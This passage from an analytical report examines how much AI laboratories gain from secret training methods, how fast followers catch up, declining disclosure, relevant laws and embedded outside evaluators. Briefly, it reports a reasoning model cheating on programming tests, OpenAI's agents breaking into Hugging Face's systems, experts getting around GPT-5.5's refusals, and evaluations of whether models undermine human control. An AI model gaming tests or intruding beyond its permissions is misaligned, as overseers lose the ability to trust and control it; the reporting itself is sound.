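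American policy could also make openness less rewarding. Zhou describes one bill that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models and a proposed defence law that would extend a similar ban to models derived from them. Neither had passed by mid-October. If such rules discouraged American companies from building on Chinese models, Chinese developers would gain fewer foreign users by releasing them. Taking the lead would change a Chinese developer's incentives more, because it would then have the same reasons for secrecy that OpenAI had with o1.

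### How far a laboratory can close itself off

A laboratory can close the channel through its products more reliably than any of the others, by not selling its best model. That also hides what the model can do. But the laboratory loses the income that would pay for its next data centre, so only a company with patient investors or a very large lead could afford to do it for long. Hiding only the model's reasoning costs much less, but others can still use the model's answers to copy it.

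The main drawbacks of guarding weights are expense and inconvenience. Researchers have to work through controlled systems and may wait longer for permission to run something, but they can still discuss their ideas freely. Strict secrecy about methods makes research harder, because people make progress by comparing results and hearing about each other's failures. Such secrecy makes most sense for a few large discoveries that the laboratory believes nobody else has. Keeping every small improvement secret would slow research to protect things that rivals can probably find for themselves.

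Even a careful laboratory can't stop employees from resigning, at least in California, but it can pay them well and give them interesting work, which may do more to keep a method in-house than any lawsuit. It has no control over whether a rival finds the same idea and publishes it.

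## What a secret method is worth compared with more computing power

A laboratory that keeps its methods secret slows its own research and sometimes loses sales. Whether the secrecy is worthwhile depends on how much a method improves the laboratory's models. Rivals can also improve their models by buying more chips, so researchers can express a secret's value as the extra compute needed for the same improvement.

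### Scale and secrets in 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of the difference in their test scores came from compute and how much from advantages that only some developers had. The scores are from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and are corrected for lucky guesses.

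They converted each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the proportion right divided by the proportion wrong. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. This allows for the fact that a model with a score near 100% has few points left to gain. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

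In symbols:

Yᵢ = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the log-odds for model i, and cᵢ is its training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The slope β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period effect δₜ measures improvements that all developers shared. The developer effect νⱼ measures how much better developer j's models do than a small developer's with the same compute. The remainder εᵢ is specific to model i.

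Dividing an effect by the slope turns it into a multiple of compute:

multiple of compute = 10^(effect / 0.79)

Shared progress between the first year of the sample and its last nine months was worth about 7.5 times the compute (a period effect of 0.69). Developer effects range from 2.3 times the compute for DeepSeek to about 61 times for Microsoft and Nvidia. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

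These are large factors, but the compute behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the same period. Mertens and colleagues therefore attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale. The score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. That is an increase of 2.5 log-odds. Scale added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects added 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower for its compute than expected from OpenAI's other models.

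Better methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold, and developers' own advantages contributed about as much as shared progress. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company's secrets mainly help it build cheap models that match older, larger ones, and that no company is likely to stay at the frontier without a lot of compute.

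### Converting a secret into compute and time

Suppose a laboratory has a secret method worth ten times the compute. By the study's slope, the method adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that would have scored 50% now has odds of e^0.79, or 2.2 to 1, which is a score of about 69%. The same secret is worth fewer points to a model that is already very good or still very bad:

| Score without the secret | Score with the secret |
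|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 95% |

A rival without the method can get the same result by waiting until it has ten times as much compute. If its compute grows fivefold a year, roughly the recent pace for frontier models, this takes:

log(10) / log(5) ≈ 1.4 years

A secret method worth twice the compute gives a lead of about five months over a rival, and one worth 61 times the compute gives two and a half years. These figures assume that the rival's methods stay the same. If those methods also improve threefold a year, the lead from a secret worth ten times the compute falls to ten months.

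The slope has a standard error of 0.19, so its true value could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2. A secret method is worth more compute if the slope is lower, because adding compute then raises scores less. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of only 0.47 among the larger models from major developers. At that slope, ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to only 61%. A method that raised it from 50% to 69% would be worth about 49 times the compute, or 2.4 years of fivefold annual growth.

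### Problems with the estimate

A high developer effect doesn't prove that a company has a secret algorithm. Mertens and colleagues also count good datasets, fine-tuning, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers as part of the effect. A developer that distilled a rival's model would look unusually efficient, because the calculation leaves out the compute the rival used. A company may also be better than others at using published methods.

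The estimates are least reliable for the companies whose secrets matter most. By the formula, OpenAI's developer effect is worth about ten times the compute, but within the usual margin of error the multiple could be anything from 0.2 to 550, so the effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are not distinguishable from zero either. The largest effects belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, neither of which had the best model in the sample. Nvidia also drops from first place to last when the comparison includes only larger models from major developers.

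Secret methods can't easily explain why efficiency varies so much among each company's models. If a company had a recipe that worked for everything, all its models should be fairly efficient. Some of the variation probably comes from models specialised for other tasks, and some from experiments that went badly.

The compute figures are another weakness. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates of its size and training data, which they describe as very uncertain. These give about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, released two years earlier. Fivefold growth a year would give only a 25-fold increase over that time. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high, the study overstates the contribution of scale. An overestimate would also help to explain the negative remainder, because it would make the model look less efficient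 than it was.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model. Scale was still the largest contributor to progress, at 1.5 log-odds compared with 0.7 for shared progress. But they put DeepSeek-V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what their formula gives if it counts all 671 billion parameters. The model uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times less. With that figure and the same slope, scale would contribute about 0.5 log-odds, less than shared progress. This corrects only one comparison rather than the whole regression, but it suggests that the study counts some improvements in design as scale.

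The sample also misses the main advance of its final months, reasoning models, which began to spread soon after the middle of 2024. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use to answer questions. The study finds no shared progress after the middle of 2024, since the period effects for its last two periods are almost identical. When the ten models were added, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

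A regression on past models can't measure the value of a method that makes a new kind of capability possible. GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems and o1 solved 74%, a gain of 3.0 log-odds. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 log-odds, o1's method would be worth about 7,000 times the compute. That number means very little, because the slope comes from a different test and nobody has trained a conventional model that large.

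For similar reasons, the study provides little evidence about another innovation as important as the Transformer. Its models cover less than three years, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they extrapolated for 2017 to 2023 to two scale-dependent innovations. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope rose over time, as it might if such a method had spread. It rose slightly in both later periods, but by too little to rule out chance.

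The finding that scale accounted for most progress at the frontier is plausible for 2022 to 2025, although the 80% to 90% estimate is probably too precise. The estimate is an average over many ordinary improvements, so it doesn't show how much an exceptional one would be worth.

### Whether a follower can manage with a tenth of the compute

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He asks whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Each helps to close the gap only if it benefits the company with less compute more than it benefits the leaders. If a new method doubles the efficiency of both, the gap is still tenfold.

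Ho expects inventing and copying to do little to narrow the gap, because they help the leaders at least as much. Only distillation clearly favours followers. If it cut the computing power a follower needs to a quarter, the tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, or about seven months of growth at fivefold a year.

Ho considers it unlikely that a company could match a rival with a tenth of the compute, but allows an exception for large breakthroughs such as reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as much, so DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Companies were adopting the new method at different times, and one that learned it quickly could overtake others with far more chips. But OpenAI, which invented the method, was one of the companies with the most compute, and DeepSeek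 caught up with o1 without overtaking OpenAI.

He also points out that the gap between Chinese and American models has stayed roughly constant, and he thinks the gap in total compute has too. This fits his view that compute largely decides who leads. But the gap between models would look much the same if methods spread quickly and the remaining difference came from compute, so it doesn't show how valuable a secret method would be if a company kept it.

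Ho doubts that the compute gap will narrow much within two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips. Chinese companies could make up some of the shortfall by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Ho says his evidence is limited.

### How fast the compute needed to catch up falls

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an estimate that looks much better for followers. It examines models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it identifies the first model to reach that level and each later model that did so with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models shows how fast the compute needed for that level fell. Depending on how the levels are combined, it fell 16-fold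 or about 60-fold a year. At the higher rate, the compute needed halves every two months.

Most other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Their central estimate was sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. They also tried a method much like MIRI's, which they considered unreliable, and got rates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

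These rates determine how long it takes before a developer with a tenth of the original compute can reach the same capability:

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 3- to 4-fold | 20 to 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | 10-fold | 12 months |
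| MIRI, lower figure | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60-fold | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's eight-month halving time covers only improvements in pretraining. MIRI's figure also includes later training and distillation, so it counts the help a follower gets from the leader's own model. MIRI's figure is therefore reasonable for estimating how soon someone else will have a capability, but it exaggerates how quickly anyone could improve without a leader to learn from.

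One objection is that a few inefficient models drive MIRI's result. If the first developer to reach some level of capability does so by making up for poor methods with enormous compute, the next ordinary model to reach it will look like a huge advance. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues warn that treating this as a monthly trend would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, every year.

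MIRI answered the objection by removing two suspected outliers, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The higher figure fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the lower one stayed at 16-fold, so these two models can't explain the whole result. But the rates for individual levels of capability ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the method is very sensitive to which models are in each group. Newer models may also do better on benchmarks because their developers trained for them, and reasoning models use more compute on each answer, which the training figures leave out. For the following year, MIRI expected a rate of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of it being between twofold and 200-fold.

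Even a high rate doesn't contradict Ho's argument. If the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can match today's best model in ten months. By then the leader will have a better one. This fits the measured lag of three to ten months for open-weight models.

### If part of the progress stays private

All the catch-up estimates come from a period when many methods spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of what might happen if fewer methods spread. In the model, a follower spends the same amount on training every year, while a frontier developer spends more each year. The follower's effective compute still grows, because chips get cheaper and better methods become available to everyone.

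They assume that chips provide 1.36 times as much compute per dollar each year, methods improve 2.8-fold and the frontier developer spends three times as much:

follower: 1.36 × 2.8 ≈ 3.8-fold a year

frontier: 1.36 × 2.8 × 3.0 ≈ 11.4-fold a year

The follower moves along the same path at about 55% of the frontier's speed (log(3.8) / log(11.4)), so it takes 1.8 years to make the progress the frontier makes in one.

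Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leading company could keep some of its improvements to itself, which would slow the follower down. Their growth rates let us calculate by how much. In every case in the table, the frontier improves its methods 2.8-fold a year, while the follower receives all of this improvement, half of it (on a logarithmic scale) or none.

| Improvement the follower receives | Growth of its effective compute | Speed compared with the frontier | Time to match one year of frontier progress |
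|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8-fold a year | 55% | 1.8 years |
| Half | 2.3-fold a year | 34% | 3.0 years |
| None | 1.4-fold a year | 13% | 7.9 years |

Keeping half of the improvements private would therefore increase the follower's lag after one year of frontier progress from ten months to two years. If the follower received none of the improvements and could rely only on cheaper chips, the lag would be almost seven years.

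The calculation assumes that the follower invents nothing and never increases its spending. Neither is true of companies such as DeepSeek, and the lag of open-weight models has not grown as fast as the calculation predicts. The assumptions are more realistic for a university group with a fixed budget. The calculation also treats the frontier as a single developer, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can have different secrets and may also be hiding them from each other.

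How much a lag matters depends on the capability. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, a follower whose effective compute keeps growing exponentially will eventually get arbitrarily close to the leader. If the measure has no upper limit, the gap can persist or grow.

They illustrate this with data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023, and the follower moves at 55% of that speed. Their formulas then give:

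| | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier's time horizon | 11 hours | About 1,300 hours |
| Follower's time horizon | 1.3 hours | 18 hours |
| Frontier's success on one-hour tasks | 89% | 99.8% |
| Follower's success on one-hour tasks | 56% | 92% |

The follower nearly catches up on one-hour tasks, where the gap shrinks from 33 percentage points to seven, but the difference in time horizon grows from ten hours to well over 1,000. Fogelson and colleagues do not intend these figures as forecasts, and time horizons have grown faster than this since 2024.

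A secret method might therefore give only a temporary advantage in a task such as writing routine software, if customers stop caring about improvements once a model is reliable enough. The advantage could last longer in research, where a model that can handle larger projects is always more useful. It could also last when only the best model wins, as in a competition for a single government contract, because a follower with a slightly worse model could get nothing.

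### When a secret would give a lasting lead

A secret method helps most if the company that has it also has plenty of compute. If a small team has a method worth ten times the compute but only a tenth of the leaders' chips, it only matches them. A company that already has ten times as much compute as a rival would use the same method to extend its lead to 100-fold. If the rival's compute grew fivefold a year, it would need almost three years to reach that level without the method. A small team with a very large breakthrough could still overtake everyone, but it would have to grow before rivals learned the method.

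The lead also depends on how long the secret lasts. As long as nobody else has the method or an equivalent one, a constant tenfold gain keeps the company 1.4 years ahead of a rival that has the same amount of compute, growing fivefold a year. Once the method gets out, the rival can catch up with a training run that takes a few months. A company that wants a lasting lead needs either a method that nobody else discovers or a steady supply of new ones.

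A simple calculation shows what a steady supply would be worth. Suppose a company improves its methods 2.8-fold a year, makes all the improvements itself, and loses each one to its rivals after a fixed delay:

efficiency lead = 2.8^(delay in years)

A delay of 130 days, like the one between o1-preview and R1, gives a lead of only 1.4-fold, while a one-year delay gives 2.8-fold. If rivals took three years and five months to find each method, as outsiders did with Cocks's cipher, the lead would reach 34-fold. Lengthening the delay can therefore be worth more than buying several times as many chips, but only if rivals don't make similar discoveries in the meantime.

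A method that helps more at larger scale would give its owner a growing lead. If its gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, the gain rises by about 60% a year, so a tenfold advantage would become more than 40-fold after three years. A rival that bought chips at the same rate would fall further behind each year until it learned the method.

Secret methods would also become more valuable if compute grew more slowly. A tenfold gain equals 1.4 years of compute growth if compute grows fivefold a year, but 3.3 years if it only doubles. Mertens and colleagues doubt that compute can keep growing at its past rate. If it can't, progress will depend more on better methods, and companies will have a stronger reason to hide them.

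A large laboratory could stay ahead for much longer than OpenAI did with o1 if it had a pretraining method whose benefits depended on scale and which could not be detected from its products.

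## What outsiders can see as laboratories publish less

If a company's products did not reveal such a method, outsiders would have to learn about it from a paper, a legal filing or someone allowed inside the laboratory. Papers used to be enough, as with the Transformer and GPT-3. The leading laboratories no longer explain their best models in papers, although they still publish a lot of other research.

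### How laboratories stopped explaining their models

OpenAI made the clearest break with open publication in March 2023. Its report on GPT-4 ran to almost 100 pages, mostly test results and safety work, and gave no information about the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

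Google tightened its publication rules in stages. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that February to share papers only after their work had gone into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had added more internal reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper he could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now. DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish. DeepSeek took less than six months to match o1, so the strongest rivals may have already worked out most of what an embargoed paper contains by the time it appears, though universities could still learn from it.

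Meta began to publish less about its models while it was still releasing their weights. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave the model's size, training compute and amount of training text. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it provided the weights but no comparable paper. A year later it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark and kept the new model's weights closed. But it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

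OpenAI became slightly more open in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone could inspect the architecture, which used well-known components, but OpenAI disclosed much less about the data and training. What it was willing to release may be quite different from what it uses in its best models.

### How much less they disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models. The questions range from the compute used in the final training run to the company's policy on whistleblowers. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their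 scores.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data (15% of the available points), how people use their models (25%) and the compute behind them (26%). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into building the model.

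The fall in the average overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the test. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some of the revised questions became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below the average, and only half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024.

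Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five. The new questions could easily account for a loss of five or six points. A few direct comparisons give better evidence of a real decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its leading model, but it disclosed no figure in 2025.

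The Index is also a poor measure of secrecy about methods. Only three of its questions cover them, on whether the company discloses the stages of training, the purpose of each stage and the code, so a company could hide its most important method and lose hardly any points. About half of the companies disclosed the stages and purposes, fewer than in earlier editions, and only IBM released the code.

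Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 and made it open source for four. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source training code were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the parameter count, amount of training data and training time for several of their largest models.

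Outsiders can still estimate a model's training compute from which chips the company used and for how long, or from the model's size and the amount of training text. If they have none of this information, they can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know.

This last approach fails if the company has a secret method. If it trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP using a method that made training ten times as efficient, outsiders would estimate 10²⁶ FLOP, attribute the improvement to chips and have no reason to look for a new idea.

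### Fewer papers or less informative ones

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) counts 12,520 papers from 2021 and 44,832 from 2025 in the main AI category of the arXiv website. Universities produced the most. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites earlier studies in which the number of papers by company teams, and by mixed company-university teams, was growing considerably. None of these figures shows that the leading laboratories publish fewer papers.

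Both works group all companies together, from frontier laboratories to firms that do a little AI research, so they can't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind publishes less than before. A laboratory's share of all papers wouldn't show it either. If a laboratory had published the same number of papers in 2021 and 2025, its share of that category would have fallen by 72% because everyone else published more.

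Even a good count of papers would miss changes in their content. The Index gives some idea of these changes because it scores information about how a company built a model separately from information about the model's risks. The table shows the percentage of available points that six companies earned.

| Company and model | Training compute | Basic facts about the model | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
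|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 25 | 60 | 80 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22 | 75 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44 | 75 | 20 | 20 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 11 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed very little about how they built their models but more than the other four companies about the dangers. The three companies that released weights disclosed more about how they built their models and less about the dangers. A reader would learn more from DeepSeek about how reasoning models work and more from Anthropic about whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

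Companies can publish safety and interpretability research more freely because it seldom helps a rival build a better model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. The paper does this without disclosing the model's size or how Anthropic trained it.

Safety papers occasionally reveal details of how models are trained. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) describes a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks by getting around the automatic tests. Readers could infer that OpenAI trained such models on programming tasks and used tests to score the answers. DeepSeek had already published the same idea, so OpenAI lost little by revealing it.

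The laboratories also keep some safety work to themselves. Shlegeris thinks employees' most important advantage over outsiders is their knowledge of how companies train models to behave well and what tends to go wrong. For example, outsiders know very little about how the leading companies shape a model's character.

### Models that only their developers can use

Outsiders can at least test a model once a company sells it, but not while the company is using it only internally. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Shlegeris. He thinks companies now face too much competition to delay most models that long.

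Anthropic usually releases its models to the public, but in 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had strong hacking skills. It published test results about a month after its staff began using the model, so outsiders still had some idea of what Mythos could do.

Restricting access to Mythos did not keep similar hacking capabilities off the market for long. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which seemed about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, or slightly worse. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Two companies reached a similar level at about the same time, so Mythos's hacking skills probably did not come from a method that only Anthropic had.

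Outsiders found it harder to check OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 than the model's capabilities. OpenAI relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. The institute's experts found a general way around the refusals in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

OpenAI gave a different kind of glimpse of an unreleased model in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts the model had produced. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

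The manuscripts are strong evidence that such a model is possible, because mathematicians can check the Lean proofs without trusting OpenAI or having access to the model. By contrast, when OpenAI announced o1, outsiders had to trust the scores it reported for the full model. A rival can also see which kinds of problem the new model solves and use the finished proofs to train its own. DeepSeek matched the Olympiad result in about four months with little more than scores and finished proofs to go on.

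A finished proof doesn't show how the model found it, how the developer trained the model, how much compute it used or how often it failed. As an invented example, suppose a model produced 722 correct results. If it made 1,000 attempts, its success rate would be 72%, and it would be extraordinarily good at mathematics. If it made 100,000 attempts, its success rate would be 0.7%, and the company's main advantage might be that it could pay for so many attempts. An outsider who saw only the 722 successes could not tell which was the case.

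Products can also make the underlying models harder to study. AI companies increasingly sell complete applications, such as research assistants and programming agents, which carry out many steps before they return a result. Shlegeris expects outsiders to learn less from these than from direct access to a model, because they can't always tell what the model is doing. Companies have a reason to keep selling applications, since they have higher profit margins.

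### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires the most information about methods. Since August 2025, developers have had to document each new general-purpose model's architecture, number of parameters, training techniques, main design choices, data and compute. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must keep any trade secrets in it confidential. The public gets only a summary of the training content, including the names of large datasets and the websites that supplied the most text.

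Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. Training DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

The Act is less clear about the duties that apply to a model a company never sells. It generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be covered. A company that used a powerful new model only to speed up its own research could therefore dispute what it had to tell the AI Office.

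California addresses internal use more directly. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

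The public can't obtain these summaries through California's public records law. Companies may remove trade secrets from the documents they must publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not require a developer to explain its training methods to anyone.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and also lets companies protect trade secrets. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, while California normally allows 15 days.

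A breakthrough in efficiency could also take a model outside these laws, because they use training compute as a measure of how powerful a model is. A developer whose method was 100 times as efficient could match an ordinary 10²⁷-FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have duties because of their other models, but a small team that had never trained a model above the threshold would not have to tell California anything, even if it had the best system in the world.

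### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further than the law requires by letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training and talk to staff. Later that month, both companies and several others signed a White House accord, promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that no uniform rules exist for such work, so evaluators have to negotiate with much more powerful companies.

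Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work and also runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it examines. In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

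OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise to give them access to source code, training data, monitoring systems, unfinished models and the researchers who do the work. METR will look for dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assess whether OpenAI's own monitoring would catch it. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

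The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, has published the most detail about its terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine human control, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI would notice. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access is limited to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. Its researchers can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

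Apollo can publish its own conclusions and say when OpenAI's redactions have weakened the evidence for them. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that these terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

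The companies' concern about secrets explains many of these limits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they worried that evaluators could take valuable information to a rival. They discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. In early October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

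Sharing a secret with evaluators adds less risk of a leak when many people already know it. Suppose again that each person has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. If 100 employees know it, telling six evaluators raises the chance of at least one leak from 63% to 66%. If only ten employees know it, telling six evaluators raises the chance from 10% to 15%. A laboratory therefore has little reason to hide methods that many of its employees know from evaluators, but more reason to hide a discovery that it has confined to a small team.

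If OpenAI has discovered a new method, that might be what the public most needs to know. But Apollo is examining how particular models behave, and nobody has asked it to find out whether OpenAI has such a method or how much faster OpenAI could progress with it. If Apollo came across one in the code, OpenAI could prevent it from publishing the details. Apollo could still warn that a model was dangerous, which would be useful even if it couldn't explain how OpenAI had built it.

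Outside investigators depend heavily on the company's cooperation, as an earlier investigation shows. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They needed six days over three visits, and got a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then removed non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but acknowledged having considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

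### Whether open developers fill the gap

One reason to worry less, according to Shlegeris, is that outsiders can learn most of what they would want to know about training from open-weight models, including how reinforcement learning works. Their developers still keep some details secret, such as the mixture of training data, but he doesn't consider those important. Companies used to have a few algorithmic secrets, and he thinks outsiders now know most of what matters for safety about them.

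The history of reasoning models supports him, since DeepSeek explained a method that OpenAI had hidden. But open weights do not guarantee a full explanation. The three most influential open developers that Wan and colleagues assessed, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, scored only 30 on average. All three disclosed how much training data they used, but none disclosed the mix of languages and subjects in it. If better data accounts for most of the recent progress, as Epoch AI suspects, these developers are leaving out some of the most important information.

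Outsiders also find it hard to learn what didn't work, because failed methods never become products that outsiders can see. Shlegeris says, for example, that OpenAI's staff knew well before others that more reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains in capability. DeepSeek was unusually open about its failures with tree search and process reward models.

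OpenAI's unreleased mathematical model is a harder test of Shlegeris's argument, because no open-weight developer has announced comparable results. *DeepSeekMath-V2* may describe the closest public method, in which one model grades another's proofs. OpenAI may have used a similar method with far more compute, or it may have found something new. Outsiders can't tell which from the published papers, because these describe only what open developers have done.

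Outsiders were in the same position after OpenAI announced o1, until DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published their methods 130 days later. During such a delay, a government has to guess who else could soon have the capability. If OpenAI's mathematical results come mainly from compute, only a few companies could repeat them soon, but if they come from a simple new idea, anyone with a strong base model might be able to.

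## Whether secrecy gives society more time to prepare

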